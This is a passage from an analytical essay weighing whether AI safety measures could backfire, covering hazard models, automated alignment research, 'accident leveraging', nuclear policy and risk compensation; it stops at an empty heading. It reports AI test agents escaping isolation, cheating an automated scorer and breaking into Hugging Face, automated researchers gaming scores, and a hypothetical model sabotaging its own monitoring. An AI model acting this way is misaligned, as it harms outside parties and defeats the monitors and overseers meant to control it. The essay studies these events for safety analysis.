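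If the rate starts at 1% and falls by 5% a year, the rates add up to 1%/0.05, or 0.2, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. If the rate is instead 1% divided by the year number (1% in year one, 0.5% in year two), the sum grows without limit, even though the rate falls towards zero. For indefinite survival to be possible, even a time of perils has to be followed by a risk that keeps falling, because a constant risk, however low, also adds up to infinity.

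The zeros in the last column may matter little in practice. When the rate is 1% divided by the number of the year, the chance of survival would take about 10^30 years to fall to 50%. Certain Failure might then be true without giving anyone a reason to act differently.

*AI Survival Stories* is about the next few thousand years. Surviving that long requires the risk to be very low, but not zero. A 90% chance of surviving 3,000 years at a constant hazard rate would require a rate below about one in 28,000 per year.

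Risk builds up more slowly if the risks in different years share a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems pose no danger and a 50% chance that they pose a danger of 0.2% a year. The average risk in the first year is 0.1%, the same as the constant rate in the table, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 57% instead of 37%. Anyone who thinks the problem might turn out to be easy should therefore reject Certain Failure, even if they think it will probably be hard.

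The estimates in *AI Survival Stories* also fall well short of certainty. The paper describes four layers of protection: a scientific barrier to powerful AI, a ban on it, AI systems with harmless goals, and reliable oversight. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The chance of destruction is 6.25% if each layer has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. The paper calls the 90% case too optimistic and argues that it is hard to avoid a risk of at least 5%.

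In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that this method gives an upper limit on the risk, because people might survive in a way the list leaves out. They are willing to add a fifth possibility, in which AI systems with good goals restrain those with bad ones, but they doubt their estimates are much too high.

Two of these three philosophers also wrote the anti-safety argument. The two papers are consistent, because a failure that kills 10,000 people is much more likely than the destruction of humanity. But if the chance of destruction is 6.25%, or even 66%, a safety measure may lower it, and a full case against the measure has to account for that.

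### A model in which safety research reduces the hazard

How quickly the hazard might fall is partly a question about research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The monthly hazard rate depends on three things:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

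Here F is the current level of AI capability, h(F) is the danger of using systems at that level, and k(F) is the danger of each further step in capability, so faster progress adds more danger per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge. At the usual level of effort, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. A hazard of 5% a month would fall to about 1.8% a month after a year if capability and the speed of progress stayed the same.

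In the main scenario, capability grows over an 18-month period, and the chance of catastrophe during that period is 75%. By the end, safety knowledge has reduced the hazard to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be, but capability has grown so quickly that three quarters of the total hazard falls in roughly the last three months.

Nobody has measured any of these numbers. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The same scenario puts the risk at about 40% under strict regulation, and Gan chose the rate of safety learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would also give about 40%. The result depends heavily on that rate.

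| What a year of safety research multiplies the hazard by | Chance of catastrophe at the original speed | Chance after companies adjust their speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 86% | 89% |
| 0.36 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.27 | 63% | 66% |
| 0.21 | 51% | 59% |
| 0.13 | 32% | 44% |

More productive safety research lowers the risk in the model, but the companies respond by racing faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

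Two of the model's assumptions are optimistic. It assumes that each unit of knowledge reduces the hazard by the same proportion, so every tenfold reduction takes about 27 months of research. If there is a Perfection Barrier, later reductions should take longer.

The model also leaves out any danger after the 18 months, on the assumption that the most advanced AI, if people still control it, could help make its successors safe. This ensures that the total hazard is finite. If a risk of 0.1% a year remained afterwards, the chance of surviving both the 18 months and the next 1,000 years would be about 9%, compared with 25% for the 18 months alone.

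Every catastrophe in the model is equally severe because it wipes out everything the companies hoped to gain, so in effect every failure reaches a ceiling on harm. Researchers can therefore use the model to study how likely a catastrophe is, but not to test whether a later one would be worse.

### Whether AI can speed up safety research

If AI systems could do safety research, safety knowledge might grow much faster than in Gan's main scenario. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some direct evidence. In its experiments, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one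 for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and built on whatever scored best. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

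Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether each generation of AI can help make the next one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version ended with an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The early version had already received some alignment training before Sonnet 5 began, so Sonnet 5's data does not account for all of its score.

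These results are good evidence that AI can speed up safety work when there is a reliable way to score it, but weaker evidence that the hazard rate will fall quickly. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Nobody knows how much a better score on such tests would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

The most dangerous failures may also be the hardest to score. Some are so rare or so new that no test for them exists. Others may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so each experiment takes days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, whereas Optimistic Optimism requires it to improve faster.

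The automated researchers were not perfectly reliable either. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent that tried harder to cheat might be harder to catch.

Models have done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. None of the other models did clearly better than guessing.

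Part of the problem was that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, though they could test this on only 18 pairs. The human judgements were also uncertain. The researchers' first opinions matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only after the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept just the most confident answers. Even a model that matched these preferences perfectly might choose research that led nowhere.

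*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of judgement is the main difficulty. Capability researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, but safety researchers cannot safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and decide how much it proves. If people train AI systems to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most fields, but in safety research people might release a dangerous system before anyone notices them.

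Bowkis and colleagues are especially concerned about evidence that shares a hidden weakness. If each of ten independent tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If the tests all depend on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as one in ten. AI systems that do research may be particularly likely to repeat one another's mistakes if they share training data and methods. With a ceiling on harm, people do not have to reduce the risk without limit, but showing that it is below one in 28,000 a year would still take evidence that does not all depend on the same assumption.

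## Whether a small early accident prevents a large later one

People can learn from an AI failure only if they can recover from it. If a failure would be as severe as possible whenever it happened, postponing it can't make it more severe. But the safety measure that postpones it may also prevent a warning accident, a failure small enough to survive and alarming enough to change what people do. If the warning would have led people to prevent the final catastrophe, the safety measure does harm.

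### The lesson of a broken ankle

In their paper on the anti-safety argument, Cappelen and colleagues discuss learning from accidents as a possible defence of safety measures. A climber without chalk who falls from a low height may learn little from a few bruises. With chalk, she might climb higher, fall and break an ankle, and take more care afterwards. Similarly, an AI safety measure might make the first failure worse, but researchers might learn more from it about the weaknesses of the system and its safeguards.

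Their first answer is that the anti-safety argument applies to every climb, so if chalk makes each climb end worse, it makes a series of climbs worse too. But this holds only if one climb doesn't affect the next, and the learning reply is that it does. Suppose that without chalk the climber falls on Monday, suffers one unit of harm and learns nothing, then dies on Tuesday in a fall that does 100 units of harm. With chalk, Monday's fall does 10 units of harm, and she learns from it and stays at home on Tuesday. The chalk makes Monday's fall ten times as bad but cuts the total harm from 101 to 10.

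Cappelen and colleagues come close to conceding this in a footnote. They consider the reply that the first failure with safety measures would end all climbing forever, while the first failure without them would be too mild to do so. They call the reply "somewhat naive" but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

They also doubt that people could learn fast enough, because organisations apply lessons slowly, each new incident is another chance of disaster, and different AI systems may interact in unexpected ways. These doubts are reasonable, but they are equally good reasons to doubt that a small early accident would teach people how to avoid a large one.

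Learning from accidents can count for or against a safety measure that replaces a smaller failure with a larger one, because an accident can be too small to alarm people or too large for them to recover from. Suppose people ignore any AI accident that kills fewer than 1,000 people, and ban more powerful systems after any larger one that they survive. A measure that replaces a failure killing 100 people with one killing 10,000 would then lead to a ban, while a measure that replaces a failure killing 10,000 people with one that kills everyone would prevent a ban.

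### A city saved in 2030

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives an argument against preventing accidents, based on what people learn from them. In its Crucial Scenario, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts the development of AI. By 2040 companies have built a system that can get past that technology, and the system destroys humanity.

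They conclude that accident prevention has a hidden drawback, because it may make a ban on more powerful AI less likely. Such a ban would be hard to achieve anyway, since many people do not regard AI as an existential threat, the profits are tempting, and a developer that stops may fall behind its rivals. A serious accident could persuade people of the danger and help governments agree on what to ban, for example the capability that caused the accident.

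Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a larger accident is more likely to lead to a ban, but also less likely to happen. To lead to a ban, an accident would have to be clearly the fault of an AI system, and one that developers could not easily have avoided by adjusting the system. They add that a near-accident might be enough, and that people who wanted a ban might fake one.

They propose "accident leveraging", working to ensure that any accident or near-accident leads to a ban on research into potentially dangerous AI. They say supporters of this approach may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for accidents afterwards over laws that require a licence before release, because laws of the first kind are less likely to prevent accidents. They also advise holding the whole industry responsible instead of a few bad actors. But they do not conclude that people should let any particular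 accident happen, since preventing it has direct benefits and may hardly change the chance of a ban.

The Crucial Scenario assumes that losing the city would have led people to stop AI development, and that saving it does nothing to make the later system safer. These are the two hardest things to know, and someone making a real decision would have to estimate the probability of each.

### When an early accident would save lives

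Suppose a final catastrophe of size M will happen unless something prevents it. An early accident would do harm s and would prevent the catastrophe with probability q. A safety measure would stop the early accident, and would itself prevent the catastrophe with probability r, perhaps because researchers would learn from it how to control stronger systems. The expected harm is then:

- without the measure: s + (1 − q)M
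- with the measure: (1 − r)M

The measure is worse if (1 − r)M is greater than s + (1 − q)M, which simplifies to

q − r > s/M.

| Harm from the early accident (s) | Harm from the final catastrophe (M) | How far q must exceed r for the measure to be worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths | 8 billion deaths | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1 million deaths | 8 billion deaths | 1 in 8,000 |
| 400 million deaths | 8 billion deaths | 1 in 20 |
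| 10,000 deaths | 10^16 lost lives | 1 in a trillion |

For an accident that kills 10,000 people, the measure's expected effect on total deaths depends almost entirely on whether q or r is larger, because the 10,000 deaths hardly change the total. The measure adds about 80 million expected deaths if q is 2% and r is 1%, and prevents about 80 million if the two figures are reversed.

If the harm from the final catastrophe had no limit, s/M could be arbitrarily close to zero, and the slightest advantage of q over r would justify sacrificing a city. A limit prevents this, but the advantage q needs is still far too small to measure. The enormous size of the final catastrophe makes a safety measure that might prevent it as valuable as an accident that might, so it doesn't favour either side.

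### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the final catastrophe is otherwise certain. If the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, q needs ten times the advantage, which is still only 1 in 80,000 for an accident that kills 10,000 people.

The benefits lost to a ban matter more. If an accident prevents the catastrophe by ending AI development, people also lose what safe AI would have brought. Suppose that loss is a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. The measure is then worse only if q − r is greater than s/M + q/10. Ignoring s/M, which is tiny, q would have to be at least 11% larger than r. For example, if r were 9%, q would have to be above 10%.

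There may also be other warnings, and the more of them people expect, the less any one adds to the chance of a ban. Suppose five accidents will happen whatever people do, and each independently has a 10% chance of leading to a ban. Together they have a 41% chance of doing so. Allowing a sixth would raise that to 47%, an increase of six percentage points, not ten.

An accident could even make the final catastrophe more likely, in which case q would be negative. A government might respond by moving AI research into secret military projects, or the accident might leave society less able to withstand the next shock.

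Finally, people may be able to have both the warning and the safety measure, which the formula treats as alternatives. If a safeguard stops an attack at the last moment and its operators publish what happened, people get a warning without the deaths. In the Crucial Scenario, everyone could have learned in 2030 that an AI system had tried to destroy a city, so its argument holds only if people didn't find out or didn't care.

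### Objections to relying on accidents

Vredenburgh objects to accident leveraging on moral grounds. She imagines a regulator who believes that AI threatens humanity and that only an accident could win enough support for a ban. The regulator interprets the safety rules loosely, hoping for an accident. This seems to use the victims as a mere means to help others, which many moral theories forbid even when it would save more lives.

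Vredenburgh contrasts this with a regulator who loosens the same rules to promote economic growth. According to the doctrine of double effect, causing a harm that one foresees but doesn't intend can be permissible even when intending the same harm would not be. The second regulator doesn't use the victims as a means, but also isn't trying to cause a useful warning. Such an accident would have to be severe enough to lead to a ban but mild enough for humanity to survive. If nobody may aim for that, she says, humanity's survival is largely a matter of luck. She also points out that accumulative risks may give no warning before the final collapse.

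Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may be unnecessary and may never come. They also doubt that the strategy would work. If an AI system killed a small number of people, companies that profit from AI could describe the accident as a fixable technical glitch. After a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity, it might be too late to regain control. They worry most that there may be no serious warning at all, because a dangerous system might behave well until it was strong enough to win.

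They also argue that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will have trouble persuading others to treat it as a reason for a ban.

Their own proposal is to use public anger about jobs lost to AI. Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss as a glitch, and people generally accept that firms may replace workers with machines. But they admit it could also increase the risk of terrorism, authoritarian government and war.

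In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they know of no case where labour unrest led to a permanent ban on automation, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also doubt that unrest in one country would affect policy in others.

They reply to the moral objection by saying they support neither causing accidents nor allowing them. In one sense everyone allows accidents, since nobody does the utmost to prevent them. But they think the morally important sense is narrower, and typically applies to someone who knows they could have prevented the accident and whom others would expect to help. They want people to put more effort into getting policy adopted in response to accidents.

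This reply makes accident leveraging much easier to defend, but much weaker as an argument against safety measures. If people should still prevent the accidents they can, leveraging is only a plan for the ones that happen anyway. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the earlier suggestion about liability laws. A government that chose liability over licensing because liability would prevent fewer accidents would act much like Vredenburgh's regulator.

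### Failed rocket launches

An early accident could prevent a later catastrophe either by leading to a ban or by teaching people how to make AI safer. Someone who thinks safety measures cannot prevent the catastrophe should not expect much from better measures developed after an accident, so for that person q depends almost entirely on bans. Someone who does expect lessons from the accident to work has to explain why safety research would be useless without it.

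There is good evidence that organisations learn from failure. Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit and found that they learned more effectively from failures than from successes. Knowledge from failure also faded more slowly, and the size of a failure affected how much an organisation learned. According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), organisations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run.

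People can ignore a small failure and then learn from a large one with the same cause, as happened with the space shuttle. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis and hit one of its boosters. The mission continued safely, and NASA kept flying shuttles. In January 2003 foam from the tank of another shuttle, Columbia, damaged its wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members. *Making the Most of Failure*, published in strategy+business, reports that within months investigators had examined 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews.

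If AI developers react in the same way, near-accidents may teach them little. But rocket launches differ from AI in two important ways. A failed launch is hard to hide, while a company may be the only one to know that its AI system has misbehaved. And a launch organisation that learns from a failure usually goes on to launch more rockets, so an accident can improve safety without stopping anyone from building something more powerful.

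### Nuclear policy after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite the Hindenburg airship and nuclear power as evidence that accidents can stop a technology. They write that nobody has built a nuclear power plant "from scratch" in the United States since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, even though the accident injured no one.

This claim is misleading at best. Two new American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. They stand beside two older reactors, so the claim might be true if "from scratch" means on an entirely new site. But dozens of reactors that were under construction in 1979 also opened after the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities had cancelled dozens of others before the accident, as costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than expected. The accident probably made the decline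 of American reactor building steeper, but it neither started the decline nor led to a national ban.

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 changed how people ran reactors. That year the American nuclear industry set up an organisation to inspect plants and spread lessons between them, and regulators demanded better training and control rooms. These changes made it safer to keep running reactors.

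The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 had different effects in different countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. France went on opening new ones. Soviet engineers modified other reactors of the same design, and one at Chernobyl itself kept running until 2000. Governments also agreed to warn one another quickly about accidents that might spread radiation across borders.

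National bans do not always last. After Three Mile Island, Swedish voters backed a gradual end to nuclear power, and parliament set a deadline of 2010, but Sweden still has working reactors. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne acknowledge that none of their examples has shaped a technology for anything like the thousands of years they think an AI ban would have to last.

A ban in one country also protects that country less from AI than from nuclear power. Italy removed the danger of a domestic reactor accident by closing its reactors. If it banned advanced AI, a system built elsewhere could still cause a catastrophe that affected Italians. For AI, q therefore has to be the chance that an accident leads to a ban in every country able to build a sufficiently dangerous system.

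The size of the harm is a poor guide to how people will respond. Three Mile Island had a large effect on policy without killing anyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars more than a million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor most sources of pollution. One difference is that these deaths are spread over many places and are part of ordinary life. Another is how much people would lose by giving up the technology. Airships were fairly easy to abandon because aeroplanes could soon do the same job, but advanced AI may have no such substitute.

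### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several of its models, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. It had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with the safety group Redwood Research and published a report in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The investigators studied about 1,300 records of agents'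 work, including written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards and its response.

The agents gained nothing by it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already obtained the answers by cheating. They kept going because they thought the scorer would also check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

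The break-in exposed some private data but killed nobody, so it was far less severe than the failures Cappelen and colleagues have in mind. It is still the best recent test of how people respond to a warning about powerful AI.

OpenAI had already seen smaller warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and some agents gaining forbidden access to the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity made an internal service fail. The security team fixed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up another board. The people who led the response to the failure had not understood what the agents were doing and, as Sterri and Skjelbred feared, treated a warning as a technical fault they could fix. OpenAI now says it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

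According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents four days later and disclosed its role the next day. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own computers, the public might have heard much less about it.

Existing safety measures could probably have stopped the attack. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In another test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for the public version of ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to attack the computers it was running on.

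This resembles the Crucial Scenario on a small scale. If OpenAI had been using the monitors, there would have been no break-in to alarm the public. But the monitors would have produced their own warning, and whether anyone outside learned from it would have depended on OpenAI. After the break-in, The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. If companies did this, people could get more warnings without allowing more accidents.

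### What people did after the break-in

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and did more than it had after the earlier signs. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company moved staff to security and safety work, and it now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in this training or in tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

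These changes were substantial and delayed OpenAI's research, but the company made them so that it could continue safely. The warning led to a pause and better safety measures, and by December OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Politicians also responded quickly. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, members of the House of Representatives had a bill ready that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In early August, the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing before release, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory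 national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

On 29 September a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It did not seek damages, but asked the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI said the case was "completely without merit", but accepted that the break-in was serious. The next day a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect the same problem of competition to obstruct a ban.

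California's government sued OpenAI too, on 16 November. The company complained that the lawsuit appeared to single it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Both lawsuits blame one company, while accident leveraging would require people to blame the whole industry.

The break-in had two of the three features that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a useful warning needs. AI agents were clearly responsible, and it was alarming enough to get Congress's attention. It lacked the third, because OpenAI could point to particular safeguards that would have prevented the break-in. That may help explain why most of the responses concerned monitoring, testing and liability. The House bill would have gone further by letting the government shut models down, but that is still much less than an international ban on building more powerful ones.

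It is also hard to know how much of the political response the break-in caused. By September a bipartisan group of senators was negotiating an AI safety bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that they were motivated mainly by an Anthropic researcher's resignation over fears that AI was getting out of control. If that is right, a warning from inside a company did more to start the negotiations than the break-in.

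## Whether safety measures let systems grow more powerful before they fail

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI added safeguards and then released a newer model. We would expect this pattern if the Comparison premise is true. The premise is that with safety measures, AI will have more power when it first fails than it would have had without them. Whether this is true depends on how long a system lasts before it fails and how fast its power grows in the meantime.

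Suppose power grows by 10 units a year and the first failure would come after three years, at power 30. A safety measure that delays the failure to five years raises power at failure to 50. If the measure also attracts investment, so that power grows by 12 units a year, the failure comes at power 60. But if the measure involves slow testing that cuts growth to 5 units a year, the failure comes at power 25, less than the original 30, and Comparison is false.

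### Safety work that makes AI easier to sell

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety work that speeds up AI. It makes a model more reliable and more likely to do what its user wants, which also makes it a better product. *Notes on risk compensation*, an economic analysis posted on a forum, suggests that this training may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

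Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, notes that people now have the same worry about research into how models work internally and tests of what they can do. Safety work can also bring in money and talent, and Schmied writes that it contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He still thinks there is about a 60% chance that safety work has done more good than harm so far, though he holds that view loosely.

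Nobody can rerun the past decade without human-feedback training, so we can only guess how much difference it made. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions, and would probably have found another way to do it.

In a 2025 essay, the scientist Michael Nielsen argues that alignment work (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) brings catastrophe closer by making superintelligence easier to develop commercially. He calls it "a form of market-supplied safety" because companies profit from obedient products. He argues that markets supply far too little of the work that stops dangerous technologies from spreading. He most fears the power that AI would give to whoever used it. A cult might ask for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. One company could train its system to refuse, but others could build systems that don't, or remove the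 refusals. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

Nielsen's argument supports only part of what Comparison requires. If alignment work speeds up AI development, systems will grow more powerful faster. But a system that designs a virus on request is doing what its user asked, so aligning it better with the user would not postpone the disaster. If such a disaster becomes possible at a certain level of power, alignment work makes it happen sooner but does not raise the level of power at which it happens.

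One reader of the essay suggested that developers could align AI systems to a principle of not creating technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. Another pointed out that companies in America and China are already racing, and called alignment research the only organised effort to make the result friendly to humans. A third thought that the defences Nielsen prefers would only gain time. The point about the race matters most for Comparison, because if companies will build powerful AI whatever safety researchers do, those researchers can do little to speed it up.

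### Removing the reasons to wait

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2025 that solving the obvious safety problems in an AI system may lead a company to release it with hidden problems still in it. Company leaders and officials are unlikely to release a system, or allow its release, while it has problems they can easily see and understand, but they may not notice other problems at all. Solving the obvious ones therefore removes a reason to wait. For example, a company might hold back a model that insulted customers, then release it once researchers had stopped the insults, without knowing that the model would also sabotage its own monitoring in rare circumstances.

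One reader distrusted any argument against making an obvious improvement because others will respond to it badly. The reply was that the usual case against making AI more capable has much the same form, since a more capable system may do no harm unless somebody releases it too early. Another objection was that people with strong incentives can be very good at not noticing obvious problems. If so, fixing the insults would not bring the release forward, because the company would have released the system anyway.

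The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026) argues that safety research can help reckless companies overtake cautious ones. P(doom) is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. On this account, when researchers show that a new safeguard is needed and no law requires it, cautious companies adopt it and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it. Investors then favour the faster companies, whose more capable models also help them improve the next ones, until a reckless company leads the field. The post argues that with weaker safety research, cautious companies would fall less far behind and might still win. With strong research and a government that enforced the results, every company would slow down. The post therefore recommends spending more on policy, ideally without cutting research.

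Its author thinks the weakest premise may be that cautious companies develop AI more slowly. Schmied left this worry off his main list, partly because Anthropic, a company founded by people concerned about safety, has since taken the lead. One company's success doesn't refute the premise, but it shows that a cautious company need not fall behind. The post's story also doesn't clearly support Comparison. A reckless leader's systems would gain power faster but would probably also fail sooner, so they could be either more or less powerful when they first failed.

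### When safer technology leads developers to take more risk

People often respond to a safer device by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to companies competing to build AI, using a model of the trade-off between safety and performance (SPT). Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains the model.

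Each company in the model decides how much risk to accept. A riskier system performs better if it avoids disaster, so it is more likely to beat the competition. A safety discovery reduces the risk at every level of performance. Suppose it lowers the risk of disaster from 5% to 2% for a system with a performance of 10, and to 5% for a system with a performance of 15. The risk would fall if companies stayed at 10, but if they moved up to 15 to outdo one another, it would still be 5% and the systems would be more powerful.

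A safety discovery lowers total risk if companies can't easily improve performance any further, a limit Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Companies that care little about safety may already be at this boundary, so a discovery makes their systems safer without making them more powerful. Companies that care more have been holding back and can still increase performance. A small safety discovery may therefore reduce risk more among careless companies than among careful ones, where only a large discovery is sure to help.

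Modeling Cooperation says a safety discovery can even raise total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that are "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The model leaves out the possibility that such a discovery moves the boundary itself, as human-feedback training may have done.

*Notes on risk compensation* shows that risk can rise even without competition. A single developer chooses a level of capability, C, when the state of safety knowledge is S. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If there is no catastrophe, the outcome is worth C + k to the developer, where k is how much better a world without AI is than a catastrophe. The developer therefore chooses C to maximise

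e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

A small increase in capability raises the value of survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) per unit and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S per unit. The best choice is where the two rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is less than k, the developer builds nothing. The table sets k at 1 and compares a developer who can raise capability without limit with one who can't go above 9.

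| Safety knowledge (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 9 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 9 | 41% |
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 9 | 64% |
| 90 | 89 | 37% | 9 | 90% |

Every improvement in safety makes catastrophe more likely unless there is a limit, in which case improvements lower the chance of survival at first and then raise it. Aviation seems to have followed this second pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once flying was safe enough to be popular, further improvements made each flight much safer, because pilots had little to gain by flying more recklessly.

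This model is a problem for the reply that a ceiling on harm defeats the anti-safety argument. Every catastrophe in the model is equally bad, yet better safety can still do harm, though only by leading the developer to take bigger risks.

The result depends on the developer holding back for the sake of safety. One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that any developer was doing this and thought that none might ever do it, which would make safety work straightforwardly good. The post's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time but expected more as AI became more dangerous. The reader added that much safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which could prevent the most optimistic developer from going ahead when everyone else had stopped.

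Other theoretical work also supports risk compensation. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the danger of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high, so a safety measure that lowered the risk might restart a race. But people may not respond to risk as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, rather than on the level of risk or their attitudes to it. If companies behave like those participants, making AI safer would not by itself make them bolder. A game is weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake, but the theories have not been tested against real AI developers either.

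### Levees and the people behind them

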